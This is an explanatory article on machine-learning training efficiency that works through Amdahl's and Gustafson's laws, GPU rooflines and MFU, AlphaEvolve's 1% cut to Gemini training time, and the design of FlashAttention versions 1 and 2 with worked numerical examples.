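# Compounding and Saturation in Machine Learning Training Efficiency

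## Where training time goes and how speedups are counted

Training efficiency measures how little computing time it takes to bring a neural network to a given quality. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make its predictions good. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the usual measure of its quality is the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The largest training runs use thousands of chips, so cutting the running time by even one percent can save a lot of money.

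Engineers have made training many times more efficient through faster code for individual operations, better methods for updating parameters, and many small fixes. It is less clear whether each improvement will make room for the next, so that efficiency keeps growing by similar percentages, or whether there will be less and less left to save. The answer also matters for AI systems that write and test such improvements, because they could raise efficiency once, raise it again with each new model, or speed up all later progress.

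### One training step

A training run consists of many steps, and each repeats the same work on a new batch of text that has already been split into tokens (words or fragments of words). In the forward pass, the chip runs the batch through the network layer by layer, mostly by multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and produces a score for every possible next token. The loss measures how far those scores were from the text that actually followed. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradient to calculate new parameter values.

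One update often needs several forward and backward passes. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of chip for training) whose memory had room for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A batch of 524,288 tokens has 16 times as many tokens, so the program runs the forward and backward passes 16 times and adds up the gradients before changing the parameters.

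In the simplest way of training on several chips, each chip holds its own copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. The chips therefore compute different gradients and must average them before the update. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's online guide to training on many GPUs, describes the usual way to overlap this communication with computation. The backward pass computes the last layer's gradients first, so the chips can start exchanging them while it continues through the earlier layers. Only "exposed" communication, the part that does not overlap with computation, makes the step longer.

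Liu, Chengze and colleagues (2026), in *DMuon-2*, measured these parts on 16 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, training a robot-control model with the standard optimizer, AdamW:

| Part of the step | Milliseconds | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | 139.7 | 30.4% |
| Backward pass | 285.5 | 62.2% |
| Optimizer update | 6.5 | 1.4% |
| Exposed communication | 14.4 | 3.1% |
| Idle time | 12.7 | 2.8% |
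| Whole step | 458.8 | |

The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient with respect to the layer's parameters, and the other propagates the gradient to the previous layer.

These shares vary widely between setups, so an improvement that matters in one run can make almost no difference in another. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts whole matrices at once through a series of extra multiplications. *Dion3* (2026) reports that this extra work takes 2% of training time in a deliberately optimistic estimate for the very large model Kimi K2, and 17% in another setup. Attention, the operation through which each token draws on the tokens before it, takes a larger share of the two passes as texts get longer, because its computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Chopper*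 (2025) found that attention took about as much time as the largest of the other matrix multiplications, and more for longer texts.

### What a GPU does fast and what it does slowly

A GPU contains many identical processors that work in parallel. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists 108 of them on the A100, an older training chip. Each processor has matrix units, which only multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the results, and separate units for all other arithmetic. The matrix units are much faster. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (He, 2022) puts the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication and 19.5 trillion for anything else. The gap is far wider for the exponential function, which attention uses heavily, and it is still growing. Each processor of the newer B200 can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but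 only 16 exponentials, according to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues). The H100 before it could do half as many matrix operations and the same 16 exponentials.

Memory is similarly split between small, fast stores close to the arithmetic units and a larger, slower main memory that holds most of the data. An A100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 40 megabytes of on-chip cache shared by its processors. Google's training chips, TPUs, have the same layout of matrix unit, vector unit, small fast memory and large main memory, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains.

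A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on such a chip. It usually reads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes the result back. In his example of taking the cosine of a list of numbers twice, two separate kernels make four trips to main memory, two reads and two writes. A fused kernel, which does the work of both, reads once and writes once. It finishes in about half the time because computing the cosines takes almost no time compared with the trips. He also cites a breakdown of BERT, an early language model, in which everything other than matrix multiplication came to 0.2% of the arithmetic. Those operations ran at roughly a 250th to a 700th of the speed of the matrix multiplications, so they took a third or more of the running time.

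### Arithmetic intensity and utilization

Whether arithmetic or memory limits an operation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so to a good approximation the slower of the two sets the running time:

time ≈ max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

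An operation is compute-bound if its arithmetic takes longer than its data movement, and memory-bound if the data movement takes longer. The break-even point is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, gives a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second for the H100, so its break-even point is about 295 operations per byte.

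A layer that multiplies a B-by-D table of inputs, with one row per token, by a D-by-F matrix of parameters needs 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number, it moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, so its intensity is BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF) operations per byte. With 512 tokens, 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this is 315, just enough to keep an H100 compute-bound. With a single token it drops to about 1, and the matrix units are idle more than 99% of the time. NVIDIA lists both cases alongside ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU performs a quarter of an operation per byte, so it is memory-bound at any batch size. Faster matrix units don't speed it up, but fusing it with adjacent operations does, because that reduces memory traffic.

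Besides arithmetic and memory access, some training time is spent waiting for instructions. If the operations are small, the GPU can finish one before the computer's main processor has launched the next. Horace He estimates that an A100 could perform 9.75 million arithmetic operations in the time Python needs for one addition. Larger batches help to keep the GPU busy. In the GPT-2 example, Avesani and colleagues processed 65,000 tokens a second with one sequence at a time and 105,000 with 32.

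Utilization is the arithmetic speed that a program achieves as a share of the chip's theoretical peak. For a whole training run the usual form is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU (a FLOP is one floating-point operation), a measure from the 2022 paper on Google's PaLM model that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adopts:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

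Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per token for each parameter the token passes through. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. Many programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, and MFU excludes this repeated work. Hugging Face defends the exclusion by arguing that training time is what matters in the end.

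MFU can be low in practice. A pretraining run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached 21% on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18% with the slow stretches after restarts included. A single kernel can do much better, and the attention kernel of Zadouri and colleagues reaches 71% on a B200. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the practical ceiling for H100s and B200s at 80–85% of the official peak. If the B300 is similar, a run at 21% could become at most about four times faster with the same arithmetic, chip and number format. The achievable speedup is smaller, because a real run also contains memory-bound work and communication that cannot fully overlap with computation. The MFU figure alone does not show which of these is lowering it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that in memory-bound phases a GPU can look fully busy on a monitor while MFU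 drops.

### Three ways to cut the cost

Training time is a product of three quantities:

training time = number of steps × operations per step ÷ operations per second

Fused kernels and better overlap raise the operations per second. A mixture-of-experts network, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, needs fewer operations per step than an ordinary network of the same size. A better optimizer can reduce the number of steps, which improves data efficiency, meaning how little training data, or how few training steps, a method needs to reach a given loss. MFU reflects only the operations per second, so an optimizer that halves the number of steps does not change it. The ceiling at 100% utilization also applies only to running the same arithmetic faster, and there is no comparable peak figure for operations per step or the number of steps.

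A change that reduces the number of training steps can also make each step slower. Muon reaches a given loss with less computation than AdamW, but Liu and colleagues found that its steps took 4.6% longer at the median with standard communication routines. At that rate, Muon has to use at least 4.4% fewer steps than AdamW to break even on time, and using 20% fewer would give a speedup of 1.20 instead of 1.25. Custom communication routines removed most of this slowdown, and Muon's steps were then no slower than AdamW's in 50 of 60 configurations.

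### The arithmetic of speedups

The speedup factor is the old time divided by the new time for the same job. Percentages are easy to misread because they can refer to either speed or time. Code that is "23% faster" has a speedup factor of 1.23 and takes 1 ÷ 1.23 = 81% of the old time, so it saves about 19%. Code that takes 23% less time has a factor of 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.30.

Successive speedup factors on the same job multiply. If one change cuts a run from 100 hours to 80 (a factor of 1.25) and the next cuts it from 80 to 50 (1.6), the total speedup is 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. Ten successive 5% speedups give a factor of 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, more than the 1.5 obtained by adding the percentages. Logarithms turn products into sums, which makes long histories easier to read. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. A 5% speedup is about 0.07 of a doubling, so it takes about 14 of them to double the speed. Cutting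 a run from 40 minutes to 20 and cutting it from 4 minutes to 2 each count as one doubling.

Multiplying speedup factors gives the exact total only if each gain was measured with the earlier changes already in place. Two changes that each save 10% when tested alone can save less together than multiplication predicts if they remove the same waste. Speeding up one kernel speeds up the whole run by a smaller factor, because the rest of each training step takes as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the end-to-end speedup.

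### Compounding and saturation

Compounding means successive gains keep about the same proportional size, so efficiency grows exponentially. Five successive 10% increases in training speed shorten a 100-hour run to 90.9, 82.6, 75.1, 68.3 and finally 62.1 hours, a total speedup of 1.61×. More gains of the same size would raise the total without limit.

Under saturation, successive gains shrink towards zero and total efficiency approaches a limit. Suppose the first improvement is again 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before. The same run then takes 90.9, 86.6, 84.5, 83.4 and 82.9 hours after each of the first five improvements. Further improvements bring it closer to a limit of about 82.4 hours, a total speedup of 1.21.

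Hours saved are a poor guide to whether speedups are compounding or saturating. The savings shrink in the compounding series too, from 9.1 hours to 6.2, because each 10% gain applies to a shorter run. Shrinking percentage gains don't guarantee a limit either, because they have to shrink fast enough. Gains of 10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10%, and so on, tend to zero, but the combined speedup grows without limit. Doubling the speed takes about 620 of these gains, though, so the distinction hardly matters to an engineer.

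Both definitions are based on the size of each gain, not how often gains arrive. A team that finds a 2% speedup every week trains 2.8 times faster after a year, while a team that finds a 5% speedup every month trains 1.8 times faster. Individual gains can therefore shrink while yearly progress holds steady or rises, if improvements come more often. This makes the pace of gains a separate question for AI agents, which are language models that edit code, run experiments and act on the results without step-by-step direction. Agents might deliver one batch of gains (a one-time step) or lastingly raise the rate at which efficiency improves (a rate multiplier).

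## Amdahl's law applied to a training run

Amdahl's law converts the speedup of one part of a job into the speedup of the whole job. Take a run that lasts 1 unit of time and spends a share p of it in one part, such as attention. If engineers make that part s times faster, it takes p/s instead of p. Everything else still takes 1 − p, so the new running time is (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

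end-to-end speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). Speeding up a part that takes 40% of the time can therefore never give an overall speedup of more than 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67×. Doubling the part's speed gives 1.25×, and making it ten times faster gives 1.56×.

Amdahl's law explains why engineers measure where a run spends its time before they try to speed it up. In the robot-control run that Liu and colleagues timed, the optimizer update took 1.4% of each step and the backward pass took 62.2%. Eliminating the optimizer update would speed up training by 1.4%, while making the backward pass 10% faster would speed it up by 6%.

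### Amdahl's argument of 1967

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl of IBM responded to engineers who held that single computers had reached their limits and that further progress would have to come from connecting many of them. He wrote that about 40% of the instructions in production programs managed data. That share had barely changed in ten years, and the work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not divide it. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Throughput could then rise to at most five to seven times that of a sequential machine.

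These figures fit 1 ÷ (1 − p). Halving the 40% leaves 20% and a limit of 5, and cutting it to a third leaves about 13% and a limit of 7.5. Amdahl's paper contains no formula, but Gustafson wrote the law out as one in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) for a machine with N processors, using N in place of s.

### Two ways to make four improvements

Suppose a 100-hour training run has four parts that take 40, 30, 20 and 10 hours. One team halves the 40-hour part four times. Another team halves each part once, starting with the largest.

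| Improvement | Halving the same part: hours left | Speedup | Halving each part once: hours left | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 1.25 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 70 | 1.14 | 65 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 65 | 1.08 | 55 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 1.04 | 50 | 1.10 |
| Total | | 1.60 | | 2.00 |

The speedups shrink for both teams, but only the team that keeps halving the same part is approaching Amdahl's limit. That part's share of the run falls from 40% to 25%, 14%, 8% and 4%, while the rest still takes 60 hours. More halvings would bring the total speedup closer to 1.67× but never past it.

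The team that halves each part once gets smaller and smaller gains because it works from the largest part to the smallest. In the reverse order, the same four changes would give speedups of 1.05×, 1.12×, 1.21× and 1.40×, which look like accelerating progress but also multiply to 2×. Either way, the parts then take 20, 15, 10 and 5 hours. These are the original proportions, so a second round of halvings in the same order would give the same four speedups and bring the run down to 25 hours.

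When several parts improve, each by its own factor, the law becomes

end-to-end speedup = 1 ÷ (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

The total speedup of a training run has no upper limit if every part can keep getting faster. If the run has four parts, the largest takes at least a quarter of the time, so a team that can keep halving whichever part is largest speeds up the whole run by at least 1.14× each time. Shrinking speedups are therefore weak evidence of saturation unless one also knows which parts they came from and whether anyone has worked on the rest.

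### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system for improving programs. Gemini language models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the better ones. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini.

Such a kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses the tile size, using running times on real TPUs to guide its search. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

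Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the kernel's original share of training time. A speedup of 1.23 saves 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7% of the kernel's time. If that saving was 1% of the whole run, the kernel took 0.01 ÷ 0.187 = 5.3% of the run. If "23%" instead meant 23% less time, the kernel's share was 4.3%. Removing the kernel entirely would have saved only about 5% of the training time. That is equivalent to about five successive cuts of 1%, including the one AlphaEvolve found, and halving the training time takes 69.

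The estimate is rough, mainly because of rounding. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the kernel's share between 3% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over kernel inputs, and Gemini's training may spend more time on some inputs than on others.

The search took days. It replaced several months of engineering work according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Faster search affects how often such gains can be made, but not how much more can be gained from this kernel.

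The other infrastructure gains from 2025 did not directly shorten a training run:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centers, which would otherwise go unused.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. Later design software also caught the redundancy independently.
- For a model that Google runs on GPUs, the FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs 15% faster. Whatever the split between the two, Amdahl's law puts their combined speedup between 1.15 and 1.32. This was inference, meaning the use of a finished model.

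Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found these results impressive, but wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that Google had published too little about them to evaluate them in depth.

A year later, Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), gave no second figure for Gemini's training time. It describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs and reports a better caching policy, found in two days instead of months. It also reports a 20% reduction in the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request in Google's Spanner database, and new compiler strategies that made software take up nearly 9% less storage. In December 2025 Google Cloud was still citing the original 23% and 1%. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced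 the general release in July 2026, has no new Gemini figure either. Google may have made further training gains without publishing them, so the missing figures are only weak evidence that the gains stopped.

Customers reported much larger effects on their own training. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reports a roughly fourfold speedup in both training and inference for models of the forces between atoms. By Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible only if the changes affect at least half of the running time, and a fourfold speedup only if they affect at least three quarters. Klarna's engineers describe deep rewrites of the architecture, which can affect that much of the running time, unlike a new tiling rule for one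 kernel. Both companies' code had probably also been tuned less than Gemini's.

### The argument for saturation

The case that training efficiency must saturate applies Amdahl's law to a long series of gains. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The times of the parts add up to the running time.
2. Speeding up one part leaves the times of the others unchanged.
3. Some part of the run has no room for improvement.
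4. The workload stays the same.

If all four assumptions hold, the part that cannot be improved takes up a growing share of the run, and the total speedup approaches 1 divided by that part's original share. The reasoning is valid, so the disagreement must be about how well the assumptions describe actual training.

### Overlap breaks the sum

When chips compute and communicate at the same time, a step takes less time than the sum of its parts. *Lagom* (2026), on tuning communication in distributed training, models the duration of overlapping work as the total computation time or the total communication time, whichever is longer. If a step has 100 milliseconds of computation and 80 of communication, and the two overlap completely, the step takes 100 milliseconds. Halving the communication time gains nothing, because the computation still takes 100 milliseconds. Halving the computation time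 instead shortens the step to 80 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.25, because the communication still takes that long. Halving both shortens it to 50 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.

Here the speedup from each change depends on which comes first. Faster communication gives no speedup before the computation speeds up and 1.6× afterwards. Multiplying the two speedups measured separately would predict a combined speedup of 1.25× instead of 2×. Applying Amdahl's law to the sum of the two times, 180 milliseconds, would also give the wrong speedup for each change made alone. For faster communication, it would predict 1.29×.

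The critical path, the longest chain of operations that must each wait for the one before, determines how long a training step takes. Exposed communication lies on this path. In large runs, several kinds of communication can be exposed at different points in the step, so the survey *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) recommends scheduling them together with the computation instead of optimizing each one in isolation.

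An ordinary time profile may not show how much communication overlaps with computation. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the time per step in five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Eliminating the 55% would make that job 2.2 times faster if all of it were exposed, but would gain almost nothing if all of it overlapped with computation.

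The optimizer can also overlap with other work. The low estimate in *Dion3*, in which Muon's extra multiplications take 2% of Kimi K2's training time, assumes that 16 groups of chips each hold a consecutive block of the network's layers. The backward pass reaches the earliest layers last, so the other 15 groups can update their parameters while it is still running. Only the optimizer time of the group with the earliest layers lengthens the step, so a faster optimizer on the other 15 would not shorten it.

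When operations overlap, speeding up some of them has no immediate benefit, but overlap also lets engineers shorten a step without making any operation faster. A step with 100 milliseconds of computation followed by 30 of communication takes 130. Running the two at once can bring it down to 100, a speedup of 1.3. This kind of gain runs out once all the communication overlaps with computation.

### Parts that slow each other down

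Overlapping operations compete for the same chip. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) reports that communication slowed the computation kernels by up to 5% for a small GPT-3 model. For a version with 13 billion parameters on AMD's MI250 GPU, the slowdown was 40%, and the overlapped run took 45% longer than it would have under ideal overlap. Overlapping still improved training performance overall.

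*Leto* (2026), on recovering training runs after hardware failures, includes a simple model of this effect. It divides the time that synchronization would take on its own into three parts: the time saved by overlap, the exposed communication, and the interference, which is the extra time computation takes because it competes with communication. For ordinary dense networks, the model treats interference as proportional to hidden communication. If hiding 25 milliseconds of communication slows computation by 5 milliseconds, each hidden millisecond adds 0.2 milliseconds of computation time, so halving the hidden communication would save 2.5 milliseconds. Speeding up hidden work therefore saves a little time, but much less than its share of a profile suggests.

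*Chopper* reports that the median communication time grew along with the computation as the texts got longer. In theory, communication time should depend on the size of the network and the number of GPUs, not on the length of the texts.

A kernel can also lose part of its speedup when it runs inside a full system. *GraniKV* (2026) describes an attention kernel for serving trained models that was 15.6 times faster in isolation. Inside the serving system, the measurements implied a speedup of 9.4, 4.1 or 2.6 times, depending on how many GPUs shared the model. With more GPUs, each one holds fewer attention heads, so the kernel has less work to do in parallel. Applying Amdahl's law to the isolated speedup therefore overestimated the gain. If the original kernel took half of the running time, a 15.6× speedup would make the whole system 1.88 times faster, while a 2.6× speedup would make it only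 1.44 times faster.

Most of these interactions make the gain from any single improvement smaller than Amdahl's law predicts, so the evidence against the second assumption does little to weaken the case for saturation.

### Is there a part that nobody can improve?

Plain matrix multiplication comes closest to the part of a run that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) compared kernels written by AI agents and by human experts with the output of Google's standard compiler on a TPU. For plain matrix multiplication, the agents and the experts both achieved a speedup of only 1.03×. On six attention kernels, the better of the two achieved 2.5× to 6.7×. If a run spent 80% of its time on plain matrix multiplication, making that part 3% faster and everything else infinitely fast would speed up the whole run by only 1.29×.

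But some matrix multiplication kernels are closer to their speed limit than others. In the same comparison, the agents' code for grouped matrix multiplication, which performs many multiplications of different sizes together, ran 2.39 times faster than the compiler's, compared with 1.69 times for the experts' code. AlphaEvolve's 23% also came from a matrix multiplication kernel, one that experts had already tuned. The chip limits how fast the same arithmetic can run, and how close a kernel gets to that limit depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices.

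An optimizer that needs half as many steps is not bound by that ceiling, because it halves the time spent on every part of the run, including matrix multiplication. In Amdahl's law, p is then 1, so the limit 1 ÷ (1 − p) no longer applies. The third assumption is therefore plausible for improvements to the code but much less plausible for training efficiency as a whole.

Sometimes the part that limits the speedup is code that nobody has optimized yet. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) covers a type of layer that some newer language models use in place of ordinary attention. Replacing one of the layer's six kernels with a faster one sped up the layer by up to 1.29× in a small model. The time spent in the other five kernels limited the gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. Optimizing those five as well and combining all six into a single kernel raised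 the speedup to 2.18× in the small model, and from 1.27× to 2.74× in a larger one. These figures are maxima over different text lengths, so their ratios are only approximate, but the later work clearly gained more than replacing the first kernel did.

A series of fixes to AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, shows the same thing. Hettiarachchi (2026), in *Running AlphaFold3 (single seq mode) 3 times faster on TPUs*, started from 5.81 seconds per prediction:

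| Change | Seconds | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing data during the TPU's other work, and moving repeated calculations out of a loop | 3.56 | 1.63 |
| Three custom kernels | 2.77 | 1.29 |
| Less padding, meaning fewer dummy entries to process | 1.81 | 1.53 |

The last gain was larger than the one before it because it removed a different kind of waste. But this was inference on code without official TPU support, so there was a lot of waste to remove. The three steps are therefore weak evidence about a training run that specialists have tuned for years.

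Amdahl did not expect bottlenecks to be permanent. In his 1967 paper, he acknowledged that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome the current ones, since easy bottlenecks would already be gone, but noted that "the successive obstacles have been hurdled".

### Workloads that grow

Gustafson objected to the assumption of a fixed workload. At Sandia National Laboratories, his group ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors, and the sequential part took 0.4–0.8% of the time. For those shares, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of about 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

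The explanation is that the group had made the problems larger along with the machine. People with a faster computer, Gustafson argued, usually run a finer simulation in the same time instead of the old simulation in less time. The parallel work grows with the number of processors, while loading the program and other sequential work stay about the same. If p′ is the parallel share of the time on the large machine, a single processor would need (1 − p′) + p′N units of time for the same job, so

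scaled speedup = (1 − p′) + p′N

With 1,024 processors and a sequential share of 0.4%, this gives 1,020.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. The example supports this. A single processor would spend only about 0.0004% of its time on the sequential part of the enlarged problem, because the parallel part would take it so much longer. Amdahl's law with that share also gives a speedup of 1,020. Gustafson's result fits the formula because the larger problem had a larger p, and hence a higher limit.

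The same thing can happen in training when the networks or the texts change. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The largest single kernel, at 16.86% of kernel time, computed gradients for the models' own form of sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. This newer kernel was not as thoroughly optimized as those for ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, so the change of architecture had created a part with room for improvement.

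The effect of text length can be calculated from the number of operations needed to train one layer. *Transformer Math*, a blog post based on How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, lists these counts for B texts of T tokens each. D is the width of the network, meaning the number of values that represent each token. F is the inner width of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block needs 18BTDF operations. Attention needs 24BTD² for its parameter matrices and 12BT²D for comparing and combining tokens. Attention kernels such as FlashAttention speed up this last term, which grows with the square of the text length.

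The 12BT²D operations include comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not use (causal attention). A kernel that skips them needs about half as many operations, or 6BT²D. With the common choice F = 8D/3, everything else comes to 72BTD², so

attention's share of the arithmetic = 6BT²D ÷ (72BTD² + 6BT²D) = T ÷ (12D + T)

For a width of 8,192, and on the assumption that time is proportional to arithmetic, the value of a faster attention kernel changes as follows:

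| Text length in tokens | Attention's share | Speedup if attention is twice as fast | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 8% | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 32,768 | 25% | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 131,072 | 57% | 1.40 | 2.33 |

The same kernel improvement yields a 4% gain on short texts and a 40% gain on long ones. If an engineer stopped working on attention at 8,192 tokens because almost nothing was left to gain, they would have good reason to start again at 131,072 tokens.

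Growth can also reduce attention's share, which falls from 8% to 4% if the width doubles to 16,384 and the texts stay at 8,192 tokens. And a longer text is a different job, so the higher limit does not make the old run faster. Gustafson's reply shows that a part can regain its importance, depending on which part of the workload grows.

The percentages would change somewhat with a different layer design. With F = 4D, the share is 6% at the shortest length and 50% at the longest. Attention probably takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because it also needs exponentials, which GPUs compute slowly. How much larger depends on the attention kernel.

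## FlashAttention from version 1 to version 4

FlashAttention is a fused kernel for attention that its developers have rewritten three times since 2022. Every version computes the same function, apart from rounding, so the series shows how much engineers can keep improving the efficiency of one part of a training run, and how much of that improvement depends on new chips.

### What attention computes and why it was slow

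An attention layer gives each token three lists of d numbers, called its query, its key and its value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the second token matters to the first. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of N tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the steps are

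S = QKᵀ (the scores, an N-by-N matrix)

P = softmax(S), row by row (the weights, also N-by-N)

O = PV (the outputs, N-by-d)

A layer has several "heads", which do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The head size d is usually 64 or 128, while N is in the thousands, so S and P are far larger than the inputs and the output. With 8,192 tokens and d = 128, S and P each have 64 times as many entries as Q.

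The standard implementation used a separate kernel for each step. The first computed S and wrote it to main memory. The second read S, computed the softmax and wrote P, and the third read P and multiplied it by V. The softmax is memory-bound, so the chip spent most of that step waiting for data. In training, the program also had to keep P until the backward pass.

### Version 1: tiling, the running softmax and recomputation

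Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) designed *FlashAttention* to avoid this traffic on the A100. The chip's main memory delivers 1.5–2.0 trillion bytes a second and its on-chip memory about 19 trillion, but each processor has only 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. Their kernel therefore splits Q, K and V into blocks that fit on the chip, a technique called tiling. It computes the scores for one block of queries and one block of keys, uses them immediately and discards them.

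The difficulty is the softmax, which divides every weight by a sum over the whole row. A kernel that sees one block at a time doesn't know that sum yet. It doesn't know the row's largest score either, which implementations subtract from every score so that the exponentials don't overflow. The running softmax, which Milakov and Gimelshein had published in 2018, gets around both problems by keeping three numbers per row and correcting them as new blocks arrive: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the output before division (o). (The output is really a list of d numbers, but one is enough to show the method.) For each new block,

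new m = max(old m, largest score in the block)

new ℓ = 2^(old m − new m) × old ℓ + sum of 2^(score − new m)

new o = 2^(old m − new m) × old o + sum of 2^(score − new m) × value

The softmax is normally defined with powers of e. GPU kernels multiply the scores by a constant and use powers of 2, which gives the same result and makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a row has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3 with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the kernel processes two at a time:

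| Stage | m | ℓ | o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First block (scores 1 and 2) | 2 | ½ + 1 = 1.5 | ½ × 10 + 1 × 20 = 25 |
| Rescaling by 2^(2 − 4) = ¼ | 4 | 0.375 | 6.25 |
| Second block (scores 4 and 3) | 4 | 0.375 + 1 + ½ = 1.875 | 6.25 + 1 × 30 + ½ × 40 = 56.25 |

The output is 56.25 ÷ 1.875 = 30. Computing the whole row at once gives the weights ⅛, ¼, 1 and ½ before division, which add up to the same 1.875 and give the same output.

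The backward pass needs P again. Instead of storing it, the kernel stores the output and the softmax statistics, and recomputes each block of P on the chip. This costs extra arithmetic but saves more time than it takes. In a test with the attention of GPT-2 medium, Dao and colleagues measured both passes together:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billions of operations | 66.6 | 75.2 |
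| Gigabytes moved to and from main memory | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Milliseconds | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The new kernel did 13% more arithmetic than the standard version but ran 5.7 times faster. The standard version moved 40.3 gigabytes, which takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's bandwidth, or about half to two thirds of its running time. The new kernel moved 4.4 gigabytes, which takes 2 to 3 milliseconds.

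FlashAttention computed GPT-2's attention up to 7.6× faster than the implementation in PyTorch, the most common software library for training, but it sped up whole training runs by less. Training BERT-large on texts of 512 tokens took 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 for code that NVIDIA had tuned for a speed record (1.15×). Training GPT-2 small took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code (1.7×) and 9.5 for Hugging Face's (3.5×).

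With on-chip memory of size M, FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M accesses to main memory. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on that growth rate for every M, though a constant-factor reduction might still be possible. In their measurements, larger blocks reduced the running time only up to a block size of about 256, beyond which arithmetic and other factors limited the speed. Later versions therefore had to save time by means other than another such reduction in memory accesses.

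### Version 2: less other arithmetic and a better division of work

Version 1 reached 25–40% of the A100's peak speed, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) traced the difference to arithmetic outside the matrix units and to a poor division of work on the GPU.

Version 1 divides the output by the running sum after every block, which is slow because the division runs outside the matrix units. Version 2 divides once, at the end of the row, as in the example above.

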